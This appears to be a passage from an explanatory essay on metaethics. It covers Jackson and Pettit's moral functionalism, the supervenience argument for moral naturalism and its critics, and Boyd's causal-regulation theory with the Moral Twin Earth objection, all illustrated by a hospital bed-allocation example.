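Replacing "right" with x1 and "fair" with x2 gives T(x1, x2): if wealth determines who gets the bed, the allocation lacks x2; an allocation has x1 only if it has x2; and staff who believe that an allocation has x1 tend to make that allocation. So an allocation y is right if and only if there are properties x1 and x2 such that T(x1, x2) is true and y has x1.

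We can now look for properties that fit. Going to the highest bidder can't be x1, because such an allocation would need x2 under the second clause but lack it under the first. Going to the patient more likely to benefit, regardless of wealth, can be x1, with ignoring wealth as x2, provided that staff tend to make allocations they believe to be of this kind. Patient Q is more likely to benefit than P, so giving Q the bed is right.

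But going to the patient in greater danger, regardless of wealth, might fit just as well if staff also tend to make such allocations. If it does, giving P the bed is right too. The original version of the theory, as van Roojen (1995) summarises it in a review, avoids this by requiring that only one property fit each variable. But then no property is rightness, so neither allocation is right.

More clauses would help. Suppose the staff also believe that it isn't right to give the bed to someone it cannot help when it could save somebody else. This rules out going by danger alone, but not going by chance of benefit or by the bed program's score, which is zero for a patient with no chance of benefit. The last two methods agree about P and Q but not about every pair of patients. If one patient has an urgency of 9 and a 0.5 chance of benefit, and another has 5 and 0.7, the score favours the first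 (4.5 to 3.5) and the chance of benefit favours the second.

Real folk morality has far more clauses than this, but the difficulty may remain. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, points out that a folk morality weak enough to guarantee that some properties satisfy it may also be weak enough for several sets of properties to satisfy it. Adding clauses makes a unique fit more likely but also raises the risk that nothing fits.

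### The role and what fills it

The formula specifies a role, and some property may fill it. In the toy theory, going to the patient more likely to benefit is one candidate for the rightness role. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* quotes at length from Jackson's 1998 book. According to Jackson, we can know just from the meaning of "right" that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property fills the role. We have to discover which property that is.

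This helps the functionalist answer Moore. Jackson compares doubts about a moral definition to doubts about a long sum, which can remain even after someone has added it up correctly. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, objects that both sides of a sum obviously stand for numbers, while philosophers disagree about whether "right" stands for a natural property, or for any property at all. Zhong argues that a competent speaker who reasons well can work out from the concepts alone that triangular things are three-sided, but could analyse "right" fully and still wonder whether an act an ideal observer would approve of is right.

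These objections work better against short definitions than against the functionalist one. A functionalist expects it to seem open whether acts that maximise pleasure are right, because that is a question about what fills the role. But it should not seem open whether an act is right if it has the property that fits everything people would, on reflection, believe about rightness. It is much less clear that a competent speaker could keep doubting that such an act is right.

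The definition doesn't guarantee that any property fills the role. Suppose the output clause for "right" required a property such that anyone who believed an act had it would thereby want the act done. If there is no such property, nothing is right, and the functionalist is an error theorist. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the clause. When physicists split the atom, people stopped requiring atoms to be unsplittable rather than concluding that atoms don't exist. Jackson and Pettit also argue that moral language is too useful in settling competing claims for its terms to refer to nothing. But a non-cognitivist can also explain this usefulness, by saying that moral talk brings people's attitudes into agreement.

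### Mature folk morality

Present-day folk morality is a poor choice for T. Parts of it are prejudices that people may come to reject, and parts of it conflict with each other, so no properties could satisfy all of it. Jackson therefore bases the definition on *mature folk morality*, which is what folk morality will become after debate and critical reflection, or would become if these continued for long enough.

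This also helps with an objection that Jackson and Pettit say they often hear. Two people can argue about whether intentional killing is always impermissible except in self-defence, and they seem to mean the same thing by "impermissible" throughout, whoever turns out to be right. The objection is that the clause they are arguing about therefore can't be part of the word's meaning.

Jackson and Pettit reply that something must fix the word's meaning, and that intending to use it as others do isn't enough. People can fail to do what they intend, and the fact that two people mean the same thing doesn't determine what they mean. People also can't disagree about which substances are poisonous unless they agree about what it takes to be poisonous.

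This shows that the two people must have something in common, but not what it is. It could be mature folk morality. If both would eventually accept the same theory, that theory can determine what they mean now, and one of them is wrong about what it contains.

Hatzimoysis thinks this treats too many moral mistakes as mistakes about language. On this view, someone who says that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies would be misusing the word "right", yet the claim seems meaningful. In Jackson's useful comparison with arithmetic, a person who gets a long sum wrong has said something that could not have been true, but she may still understand all the numbers.

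### If moral opinion never converges

All this depends on people ending up with the same theory. Jackson and Pettit argue that they might, because the many people who write books and give talks on ethics must think they have some chance of persuading others. This is weak evidence, since an author can hope to persuade some readers without expecting everyone to agree in the end.

Jackson and Pettit accept that there may turn out to be several mature moralities. People would then mean somewhat different things by their moral words, and some apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. They add that every theory of moral language has to allow for this, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question.

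Robinson argues that the consequences are worse than this suggests. Two nurses might disagree about whether P or Q should have the bed, and no amount of reflection would bring them to agree. If each already means by "right" what her own eventual moral community would mean by it, they are talking past each other, and since nobody knows who would end up in which community, nobody can tell which of today's moral disagreements are real. If nothing links the nurses to particular future communities, then either their present opinions fix what they mean, and mature folk morality is irrelevant, or what they mean is vague on the points they are arguing about.

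Both options are hard to accept, because the nurses plainly seem to disagree. A non-cognitivist can explain the disagreement more easily, since one nurse favours giving the bed to P and the other favours giving it to Q, whatever their words mean. Every theory must allow for differences in meaning, but they matter more for moral functionalism than for some of its rivals.

Functionalists could instead define the moral words using only the clauses that all moral systems share. Hatzimoysis suspects these clauses would be trivial, such as "the just person does the right thing." That would make Williamson's problem worse, because many different sets of properties could satisfy a theory with so little content.

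It is also unclear what counts as maturing. Moral opinion might converge because of propaganda, and Jackson wouldn't want the result to define "right", so he requires critical reflection. But Hatzimoysis points out that if "critical" means something like "as people *ought* to reflect", the definition relies on a normative notion it was supposed to avoid. The functionalist could instead describe the process in purely non-normative terms, such as a certain number of years of informed discussion. But then we could ask whether the process might still go wrong, as with the hospital's ideal panel of doctors.

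### Whether the filler must be natural

The definition contains no moral words, but van Roojen noticed that the properties that satisfy it need not be natural, because the variables can stand for properties of any kind. If Moore's non-natural goodness exists and has the right relations to facts, other moral properties and people's choices, it fills the role.

Van Roojen also asked which words we should replace with variables. Folk morality includes words such as "reason", "rational" and "motive". If we replace these too, the formula becomes less specific and more sets of properties will fit it. If we keep them, the definition may still contain normative words, so it is doubtful that we have reduced anything.

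Jackson and Pettit replied in *Comments On Van Roojen* that they had never inferred naturalness from the definition. They had argued for it separately, from the supervenience of the moral on the natural, and they regarded this as a very strong case but not a proof. They defined natural properties as those we can ascribe in descriptive language, which is whatever language remains after we remove the ethical and evaluative words. They rejected three other meanings of "natural". It couldn't mean "not moral", since they think moral properties are natural. It couldn't mean "belonging to things in the natural world", since Moore thought goodness belonged to such things. And it couldn't mean "physical", because if immaterial souls existed, their agony would matter morally.

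In 2023 they went further, arguing that the definition itself leaves no room for properties that only moral words can capture, because it defines in non-moral words what it is to be right. They still allowed that the properties filling the roles might not be ones the natural sciences study.

The 2023 argument seems too quick. In their reply to van Roojen, Jackson and Pettit had distinguished ascribing a property from merely denoting it. "The property Moore most discusses in his first book" denotes goodness without using a moral word, but we don't learn from it what goodness is. A follower of Moore can say the same about "the property that fills the rightness role". The definition does ascribe the property of *having some property that fills the role* in non-moral words. But if rightness is the property that fills the role, the definition may only denote it, and Jackson and Pettit still need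 the argument from supervenience.

### Moral belief and motivation

The 1995 paper also tried to explain why people who judge an act right usually want to do it. Non-cognitivists can explain this easily, but Jackson and Pettit think the judgement is a belief, and it seems a person could believe an act right and not care.

According to van Roojen's account of the paper, Jackson and Pettit answer that a person can hold such a belief in two ways. She can hold it intellectually, by having all the concepts in the analysis and using them explicitly when she agrees that an act is right. She can also hold it by having the dispositions that the analysis would justify. Someone with these dispositions treats similar cases alike, regards fairer options as more likely to be right, and wants and chooses right options over less right ones. Since these dispositions make up the belief, nobody can hold it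 in this second way without some motivation to act on it.

A hospital ethicist might therefore work out from the theory that Q should have the bed, and believe it, without caring who gets it. Externalists will welcome this result. Strict internalists will say that the ethicist doesn't sincerely judge that Q should have the bed, and the appeal to two kinds of belief gives them little reason to change their minds. The 2023 version is neutral on this dispute. Its only claim here is that folk morality contains some output clause linking moral belief to action.

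### What follows about machines

Moral functionalism describes the roles of properties such as rightness, not of the systems that detect them, so it is not a specification for a moral machine, though its talk of inputs and outputs can make it sound like one. An input clause is a claim such as "killing is typically wrong", not data that somebody enters. Even if the bed program computed the property that fills the rightness role, and so always selected the right patient, it would not follow that the program was good. "Good", applied to agents, has its own role, and folk morality presumably includes clauses about a good agent's motives as well as her choices.

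The theory has more bearing on whether a machine could *judge* that an act is right. If someone added a line of code that printed "right" next to Q's name, the bed program would still have almost none of the dispositions that Jackson and Pettit describe. For example, it couldn't infer that a fairer rule would be more likely to be right. A more capable system might have many of these dispositions, but we can't use a theory of moral words to decide whether they would amount to belief, because that is a question about minds.

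### Zhong's empirical version

Zhong keeps the network of clauses and the technique of defining words by their place in it, but changes two other parts of the theory. For Zhong, we learn what roles moral properties play empirically rather than by analysing moral words. Zhong's toy theory includes the clauses that whatever satisfies basic human needs is good and that right acts tend to make people flourish. If such claims are discoveries, it doesn't matter that people who understand the word "right" can doubt them, so Moore's argument doesn't count against them.

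Zhong also identifies rightness with having some property that fills the role, rather than with the particular property that fills it. Solubility, for example, is the property of having some microscopic structure that makes a substance dissolve in water, and sugar and salt are both soluble although their structures differ. Similarly, different natural properties might make different acts right, and the acts would still have rightness in common. Zhong argues that such shared properties can explain things that a list of the properties that fill the role can't. If people riot in countries that are undemocratic, very unequal, or deny political rights, calling all these countries unjust identifies a pattern that a list of the separate conditions leaves out.

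Zhong calls this view non-reductive, and regards replacing moral words with variables as a "logical trick" that cannot reduce morality by itself. Zhong counts a property as reduced only if a descriptive discipline such as biology or psychology investigates it. Jackson and Pettit would call rightness, as Zhong understands it, reducible because the formula describes it in non-moral words, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "reduction".

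The appeal to discovery raises a more serious problem, because investigators can't find out what rightness does until something determines which property "right" names. To answer the Moral Twin Earth objection, Zhong adopts David Brink's suggestion that a moral word names the property that would govern people's use of it after due reflection. But then two communities mean the same thing by "right" only if reflection would lead them to the same property, so Zhong's version needs moral opinion to converge as well.

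## Why moral facts cannot vary on their own, and what follows

Jackson and Pettit's definition of moral words did not settle whether the properties that fill the moral roles are natural. To argue that they are, Jackson relied on supervenience, the thesis that things cannot differ in their moral properties without differing in their natural properties. Non-naturalists also accept this thesis, so their position is inconsistent if supervenience implies that rightness is a natural property.

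### Three versions of supervenience

Philosophers usually state the thesis in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It has three main versions:

- *Weak*: within any one possible world, things that are alike in every natural respect are alike in every moral respect.
- *Strong*: this holds even for things in different possible worlds.
- *Global*: whole possible worlds that are alike in every natural respect are alike in every moral respect.

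Suppose a hospital gives its last bed to Q, and this is right. Weak supervenience implies that no exactly similar allocation in the same world is wrong. But it allows that this same allocation could have been wrong even if every natural fact had been the same. Strong supervenience rules that out too, and Jackson's argument requires the strong version.

"Every natural respect" includes relations to other things, such as promises the staff made to the patients and everything that happens afterwards. The reverse doesn't hold, since two right acts can differ in any number of natural respects. The thesis describes a pattern but doesn't explain it.

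### Why nearly everyone accepts it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it were otherwise exactly like the first, with the same sum, method, customers' trust and consequences. We can construct similar cases about anything from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat, and explaining them all with one general thesis is more satisfying than accepting a long list of separate connections.

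R. M. Hare, who gave the thesis its place in modern ethics, observed that we would be puzzled by someone who called one act right and another wrong but insisted they were alike in every other way. We might suspect that this person had misunderstood the words. Henry Sidgwick had earlier said that we accept arbitrary variation in the physical world but not in right and wrong.

People who don't believe in moral properties can still accept a version of the supervenience thesis about judgements, on which anyone who treats two cases as morally different while believing them alike in every other way is making a mistake. A few philosophers have recently challenged supervenience, but Bart Streumer argues in *Standing up for supervenience* (2024) that denying it has much more implausible consequences than denying the premises of their challenges.

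It is harder to say exactly what moral features supervene on. If "natural" excludes the supernatural, two naturally identical situations might differ morally because of what spirits do in them. "Non-moral" avoids this problem, but someone who thinks goodness is pleasantness will count pleasantness as a moral property, and may think that two worlds could differ only in pleasantness. If we include every property, the thesis becomes trivial, because a moral difference is itself a difference in properties. For Jackson, the base is whatever we can describe without evaluative words. In any case, the base must include mental facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on non-naturalism points out that supervenience is much less plausible if the base leaves out pain, intentions and beliefs.

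### From eight types of act to a description of rightness

Suppose that allocations of a bed between two patients have only three natural features, each of which is either present or absent:

- A: the patient who gets the bed has agreed to treatment.
- U: that patient's need is more urgent than the other's.
- B: that patient is likelier to benefit than the other.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of act. Suppose three of them are right, meaning morally permissible.

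| Type | A | U | B | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Two acts of the same type are alike in every natural respect, because there are no other natural features. By supervenience they are also alike morally, so no type can include both right acts and wrong ones. "Right" therefore applies to exactly the acts that fit this description:

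(A and U and B) or (A and U and not B) or (A and not U and B)

The description contains no moral words. It has a shorter equivalent, "A and (U or B)", but the argument doesn't depend on that. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight types into right and not right, and we could write a description to match any of them. So people who disagree about which acts are right can all accept the argument.

But they still need supervenience. If one act of type 1 could be right and another wrong, no description built from A, U and B would pick out the right acts. Weak supervenience wouldn't be enough, because it allows types 1, 2 and 3 to be right in our world and types 4, 5 and 6 to be right in another. The description would then fit the right acts only in our world.

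Real acts have far more than three features. Thirty yes-or-no features would already give more than a billion types, and the true number may be infinite. But the reasoning is the same, as Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets it out:

1. Take every possible right act and describe it completely in natural terms, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call the descriptions D1, D2 and so on.
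2. Join them into one long description: "D1 or D2 or D3 or ..."
3. Every possible right act fits the long description, because its own description is on the list.
4. No other act fits it. An act that fitted D7, for example, would be naturally just like a right act, so it would be right too.
5. So "right" and the long description necessarily apply to the same acts.

The argument requires only that this description exist. Nobody could write it out, and it may have no pattern that anyone could learn. Jackson explains what "right" means with the definition by role, not with this description.

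The non-cognitivist Allan Gibbard reached a similar result with a different argument. He imagines a person who has already decided what to do in every possible situation: A1 in circumstances C1, A2 in C2, and so on. For this person, "the thing to do" always applies to the same acts as a very long natural description.

### Whether they are the same property

Jackson's last premise is that if two descriptions necessarily apply to the same things, they pick out the same property. Applying to the same things isn't enough without the necessity. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but an animal could have one without the other, so having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. The long description and "right" apply to the same things in every case we could imagine, and Jackson concludes that rightness is the natural property that the long description picks out.

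The usual counterexample comes from geometry. A closed, straight-sided figure is *trilateral* if it has three sides and *triangular* if it has three angles. Necessarily, all and only trilateral figures are triangular. Yet sides are not angles, so having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles.

Elliott Sober tried to strengthen the example with two machines. One detects closed figures with any number of straight sides, and the other detects anything with three angles, even if it isn't closed. A triangle sets off both, but Sober argues that its being trilateral sets off only the first machine and its being triangular only the second. If the two properties have different effects, they can't be one property. Suikkanen finds this appealing but admits it remains controversial. Jackson thinks the difference lies in how we conceive of the figure. He could add that the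 machines may be responding to different parts of the figure, its sides and its corners, rather than to different properties of the whole.

Streumer defends Jackson's premise. Stratton-Lake explains in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction* (2018) that Streumer takes properties to be ways objects can be. Being triangular and being trilateral would then be a single way for a figure to be, which we can describe by counting either angles or sides. Streumer and Jackson also worry that without the premise there would be absurdly many properties, since we can invent endless descriptions that necessarily apply to the same things, such as "trilateral" and "trilateral and such that seven is prime". Non-naturalists answer that only some of these descriptions pick out distinct properties, but Streumer can fairly ask for a principle for deciding which ones do.

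Streumer combines the premise with an argument that normative properties can't be natural. He concludes that there are no normative properties, so nothing is right or wrong and nobody has reason to do or believe anything. Stratton-Lake thinks this conclusion should lead us to reject the premise, because we are surer that rape is wrong than of any theory about when properties are identical. Jackson was more cautious than Streumer, and called the fact that the two descriptions always coincide a "strong but not apodictic" reason to identify the properties. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, argues that even naturalists should reject the premise.

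#### Suikkanen's dilemma

Suikkanen looks for a principle of the kind Streumer wants in Leibniz's law, which states that things are identical if and only if they share all their properties. Properties have properties too. Redness, for example, has the property of being a colour. Non-naturalists think that rightness has at least three properties that the long natural property lacks:

- We can know by reflection that an act is right, once we know some facts about it, while finding out that it fits the long description would take an enormous amount of observation.
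- Some of an act's features make it right, such as the fact that it makes others happy. No such selection of features makes it fit the long description, to which all its natural features contribute equally.
- Rightness matters in itself to what we should do. A natural property may matter too, but that is a further fact about it.

If non-naturalists are correct about any of these, rightness and the long natural property are different, even though they always go together. So Jackson either assumes that non-naturalists are wrong, which begs the question, or has independent arguments against them, which make the argument from supervenience redundant.

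Suikkanen grants that two properties that necessarily belong to the same things would be identical on one theory of properties. Some philosophers think that only particular objects exist, and that a property is just a function that assigns to each possible world the set of things that have it. The two properties would then be the same function. One difficulty with this theory is that a random set of objects picked from each world would also count as a property, unless the theory could say which sets are special without mentioning what their members have in common.

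The charge of begging the question is a little too strong. A naturalist can believe Jackson's premise because it keeps the number of properties down, without having considered ethics. Suikkanen does show that the non-naturalist has specific reasons to make an exception for rightness, and that a general preference for fewer properties is not enough to defeat them. Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that the three features belong to our concept of rightness and not to rightness itself. This reply is plausible about how we know that acts are right, but less plausible about why rightness matters, since our concept doesn't make rightness matter.

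#### Majors on what makes a property natural

Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, rejects a different step. Even if the long description picks out a property, and each item on the list is natural, it doesn't follow that the property is natural. According to Majors, a property belongs to a kind only if we can pick it out using the vocabulary of that kind. Electrons are physical because we can describe them in the language of physics. But we couldn't put the long description together without knowing which acts are right.

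The eight types suggest a reply. A machine with no moral knowledge could print all 256 descriptions, and one of them would fit the right acts. We need moral knowledge to tell which one, but this is a fact about us rather than about the property.

Majors's second version of the requirement avoids this reply. It requires the things that have a natural property to have something in common that is visible in natural terms. Many different physical states might realise pain in different creatures, for example, and a list of them all would necessarily apply to the creatures in pain. The states might still have nothing physical in common, so many philosophers say that pain depends on the physical but isn't a physical kind. Majors argues that this popular view would be incoherent if supervenience implied identity.

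Stratton-Lake takes the point further. If "right" and the long description name one property, we have learned that two names go together, as people learned that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, but not what sort of property it is. A green circle and a red square both fit the description "green or square", but they don't resemble each other in any way that it picks out. If right acts likewise resemble each other only in being right, the one property that both names pick out would be a moral one. Streumer would still count it as natural. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) calls a property descriptive if a descriptive predicate can non-accidentally ascribe it. This definition is so broad that Jackson's conclusion is easy to reach, but the conclusion no longer rules out much of what non-naturalists wanted to say.

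Streumer also has an argument that does not rely on supervenience. If a simple theory such as utilitarianism is true, "right" necessarily applies to the same acts as "maximises happiness", so by Jackson's premise rightness is a natural property. But whether rightness is natural can't depend on which moral theory is true, so it is natural whichever theory is true. Stratton-Lake replies that whether rightness is natural can depend on which theory is true. Moore once held that rightness is the property of producing the best outcome. If some right acts don't produce the best outcome, Moore was wrong about what rightness is.

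### What non-naturalists have to explain

Non-naturalists who reject Jackson's premise must explain why rightness, if it is a separate property, can't vary while the natural properties stay the same. Suikkanen describes a picture in which God first creates all the objects in the world with their natural properties. On the non-naturalist view, nothing is right or wrong until God adds the moral properties and the laws that connect them with the natural ones. But then it seems that God could have added different laws, or none, which strong supervenience rules out.

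Some philosophers appeal here to a principle they take from David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. The principle is hard to state well, because being scarlet isn't the same as being red, yet nothing can be scarlet without being red. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, starts from a more modest idea, that we should avoid necessary connections nobody can explain. The connection between scarlet and red is acceptable because we can explain it. To be red is to be scarlet, crimson, or some other shade of red. Naturalists who identify rightness with a natural property can explain the connection between the two just as easily, since nothing can vary independently of itself. McPherson concludes that non-naturalists have few attractive options.

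One option is to say that the same problem arises everywhere, not only in ethics. Whether something is a chair surely depends on its microphysics, though nobody expects to define "chair" in the language of physics. Critics answer that chairs can probably be reduced in some looser way, but that this isn't possible for a property that non-naturalists say is irreducible.

Thomas Baldwin suggests that supervenience follows from our conventions for using moral words, because we wouldn't call a property "rightness" if it varied on its own. This may explain why we *say* that moral properties supervene, but not how any non-natural property could meet that condition. Similarly, deciding to call something a "unicorn" only if it has one horn doesn't explain how there could be unicorns.

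Russ Shafer-Landau has offered two answers about the properties themselves. His earlier answer is that natural features wholly make up each *instance* of wrongness, although wrongness in general is a distinct property. The wrongness of a particular theft, for example, would consist of the taking, the deceit and the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this explains supervenience only if features that make up one instance of wrongness must make up wrongness in every possible case where they occur, and that is close to what we wanted to explain.

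In 2024 Shafer-Landau, John Bengson and Terence Cuneo proposed that things have moral properties wholly because of their non-moral features, and that this is part of what moral properties are, just as having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle. They leave this fact unexplained, arguing that explanations have to stop somewhere. A critic can ask why there couldn't be a property just like being morally required except that it depended on different natural features. The comparison with triangles doesn't fully answer this, because we can see why a triangle must have three sides but not why being morally required must depend on one set of features rather than another.

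Non-cognitivists seem to have an easier time explaining why two acts cannot differ only morally. They can say that the point of moral talk is to recommend acts because of their natural features, so it would make no sense to recommend one act and condemn another exactly like it. But it is unclear why this practical purpose should require us to be consistent about every possible world, including those where we will never have to decide anything.

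Supervenience therefore counts against non-naturalism but doesn't refute it. The non-naturalist has to accept at least one necessary connection that nobody has explained very well, and weigh that against the difficulties of identifying rightness with a natural property.

### Natural duplicates and functional duplicates

Suppose a doctor gives Q the bed, and a doctor in another possible world exactly like ours does the same. The doctors are *natural duplicates* in duplicate circumstances. They have the same bodies, histories, feelings and intentions, and their patients are the same too. Anyone who accepts strong supervenience must hold that if one doctor acted rightly and deserves credit for it, the same is true of the other.

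Supervenience applies to fewer cases than one might expect. If engineers built an atom-for-atom copy of the doctor this morning, the copy would have no medical training and no past promises to keep, even if it seemed to remember them. Its history would differ from the doctor's in natural respects, and supervenience doesn't settle whether those differences matter morally.

A program that matches the doctor only in function is even further from being a natural duplicate. Even a *functional duplicate*, whose inner states all had the same causes and effects as hers, would differ from her in what it was made of and how it came to exist. It might also differ in whether it felt anything, which is the point in dispute when people call machines "moral zombies".

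The doctor and the program have different natural features, so supervenience allows us to judge them differently. It also allows us to judge them alike, because things with different natural features can be morally the same. To show that a functional duplicate must be the doctor's moral equal, we would need the stronger thesis that agents' moral features supervene on their functional organisation alone. One might argue for this by claiming that an agent's moral features depend only on its mind, and that its mind depends only on its functional organisation. Both claims are much more controversial than supervenience. Jackson and Pettit point out that philosophers disagree even about whether the mental supervenes on the physical.

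The stronger thesis is false for the rightness of particular acts. Imagine two hospitals that run the bed program on identical computers. In both, the staff enter the same four numbers, and the program gives Q the bed. But in one hospital Q has refused intensive care, and nobody has entered this into the program. The two systems are alike in function and in their physical parts, but only one of the allocations respects the patient's wishes, because of a fact outside the computer.

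Someone who praises the doctor but not her functional duplicate must accept that the two also differ in some natural way. Being made of silicon is enough of a difference to satisfy supervenience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, supervenience is even compatible with the view that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants. But we normally also expect a moral judgement to rest on a reason. Nick Zangwill, for example, argues that whoever judges an act wrong is committed to its being wrong *because* of some other feature. By this stricter standard, someone who denies that the duplicate deserves credit has to explain why silicon, a missing past, or a lack of feeling makes it undeserving.

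## Discovered identities and the Moral Twin Earth objection

If rightness is a natural property, something must make the word "right" refer to that property rather than another. Jackson and Pettit think the word's place in folk morality does this. Synthetic naturalists think that causes outside our heads largely determine what the word refers to. "Water" names H₂O, for example, because H₂O was what people drank, washed in and called "water".

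### How "good" could name a natural property

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, applies this idea to "good". In his theory, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The mechanisms include fairly reliable ways of recognising instances, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. When such mechanisms exist, the property *causally regulates* the use of the word. Speakers can still refer to the property while making large mistakes. Newton's followers, for example, were talking about mass and energy even though they were wrong about space and time.

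Boyd thinks goodness is more like health than like water. Sound sleep, a steady heart and a good appetite tend to occur together, partly because each helps maintain the others and partly because the body has mechanisms that keep them in balance. Boyd calls such a group of properties a *homeostatic cluster*. No short definition captures health, and some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill, however much we know about them. But health is still a natural property, and doctors make discoveries about it.

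On this view, human goods also form a cluster. People need medical care, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation, these goods support each other. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. The cluster and the mechanisms that unify it define moral goodness. Acts, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote either. What belongs in the cluster is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from history. Boyd argues, for example, that nobody could have understood what democracy contributes before the first limited democracies existed.

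One might doubt that human well-being regulates moral talk at all, since talk of the divine right of kings in the sixteenth century served kings. Boyd replies that the doctrine was useful to them only because people used the language of rights often enough in connection with everyone else's needs. Similarly, forged banknotes are worth printing only where most banknotes are genuine. Boyd's reply seems correct, but it shows only that well-being has some influence on moral talk, while his theory requires it to have more influence than any rival property.

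### Natural but perhaps not reducible

Naturalists disagree about whether we can say in non-moral words which property "good" names.

Peter Railton thinks goodness is reducible. According to Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, what is good for a person is roughly what an idealised version of her would want her actual self to want. Suppose Q has kidney trouble and craves salty food. If she understood her kidneys perfectly, she would want her actual self to want something else, so salty food isn't good for her. Facts about Q as she actually is make this true, and her good reduces to those facts. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) equates moral rightness with what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests.

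This resembles Russell's and Lewis's definitions, but Railton offers it as a definition to accept if it explains enough, not as what "good" has always meant. For example, a society that neglects some people's interests tends to breed unrest, and Railton thinks the society's departure from rightness helps explain that unrest. He can agree with a critic who says the neglect alone explains it, because on a reductive view the neglect and the departure from rightness aren't competing causes.

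Boyd is not a reductionist in this sense. He thinks goodness is probably a physical property but denies that it must have a definition in the vocabulary of physics, or in any other reductive vocabulary. On his view, for goodness to be physical, it is enough that good things are made of physical stuff and have their effects through physical processes.

Sturgeon, who also rejects reduction, argues that moral properties belong to the natural world because they explain events. We explain some of what Hitler did by saying that he was morally depraved, and he would plausibly have acted differently if he hadn't been. Depravity can have effects even if moral words are the only ones we have for it. So naturalism can be true even if we never find a formula for goodness. But something must still connect an irreducible property with a word, and if Sturgeon relies on causal regulation for this, he faces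 the same objection as Boyd.

### Two planets and one hospital bed

The objection adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different substance, XYZ. Putnam concluded that "water" means something different on Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth who had been insisting to the locals that water is H₂O would stop arguing on learning that their lakes contain XYZ.

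Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a moral version about Martians, but the better-known one, which they first published in 1991, is about Moral Twin Earth. Combining the account that Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, gives of it with the sample properties that Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, supplies, the argument runs as follows:

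1. On Earth, a consequentialist property, such as maximising net happiness, causally regulates people's use of "right".
2. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth have moral words that look and sound like ours and do the same work. They use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and institutions and to reason about well-being, and they usually act on their judgements.
3. A different property regulates their use of "right", such as being something that one could will as a universal law. They differ from us because they feel guilt more intensely and sympathy less intensely.
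4. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" therefore means different things on the two planets, and someone from Earth who calls an act right does not contradict a Twin Earthling who says it isn't.
5. But if the two groups met and argued, they would seem to be disagreeing about what is right.
6. So moral words don't get their meaning from the properties that regulate their use.

Suppose a doctor from each planet works at our hospital, and yesterday the staff promised the last bed to P. The Earth doctor says it is right to give the bed to Q, who will benefit more. The Twin doctor says it is right to keep the promise to P. On Boyd's theory, both claims may be true. Neither doctor is likely to be satisfied with this, since there is only one bed and each thinks the other is about to give it to the wrong patient. Freiman points out that the visitor to Putnam's planet withdraws her objection when she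 learns what regulates the local word, but the Earth doctor won't.

This is Moore's open question again, in a form that the comparison with water doesn't immediately answer. Even if we knew which property regulated our use of "good", we could still ask whether that property was good.

Boyd could deny step 3. He thinks we recognise moral words in other languages by their connection with human goods and harms. If the Twin Earthlings reason about well-being as we do, perhaps the same cluster regulates their words, and one community has made more mistakes about it. Boyd expects real cultures to diverge in this way, because they have had different experiences and powerful groups have distorted their moral beliefs. Elliott and Isserow note in *Moral Kombat* that the thought experiment needs communities similar enough to seem to disagree, but different enough for their words to name different properties.

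This is a good reason to be suspicious of the example, but the argument requires only one possible pair of communities, and that pair might exist on Earth. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's description of his disagreement with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both men were well informed and had thought about the question for years. If further reflection would have led them to different moral theories, and different properties regulated their uses of "impermissible", Boyd's theory implies that they meant different things by it.

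### The same objection to moral functionalism

Horgan and Timmons think that functional definitions of moral words face a dilemma, which they introduce with an example about minds. Suppose the complete scientific theory of human psychology differs in some details from that of Martian psychology, although common-sense psychology is true of both species. If "belief" meant the state that plays a certain role in the complete *human* theory, Martians would have no beliefs, which seems chauvinistic. A functionalist about the mind can avoid this problem by using a coarser description that includes only common-sense claims about beliefs.

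If we define "right" by the whole moral theory that humans would accept after ideal reflection, then Martians who would arrive at a different theory mean something else by their word, even if they seem to be arguing with us. If we keep only the truisms, such as that right acts contribute in some way to human flourishing, too many properties again fit the definition. Horgan and Timmons raise the same dilemma for a proposal Railton explored in 1993, which defines normative words by a "job description" covering all the roles they play in thought and action.

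Jackson's appeal to mature folk morality falls on the first side of the dilemma if Martian opinion would mature differently. Elliott and Isserow quote a 2009 paper in which Horgan and Timmons press this point by arguing that, if Jackson is right, people with a different folk morality have no moral concepts, so we and they couldn't understand each other.

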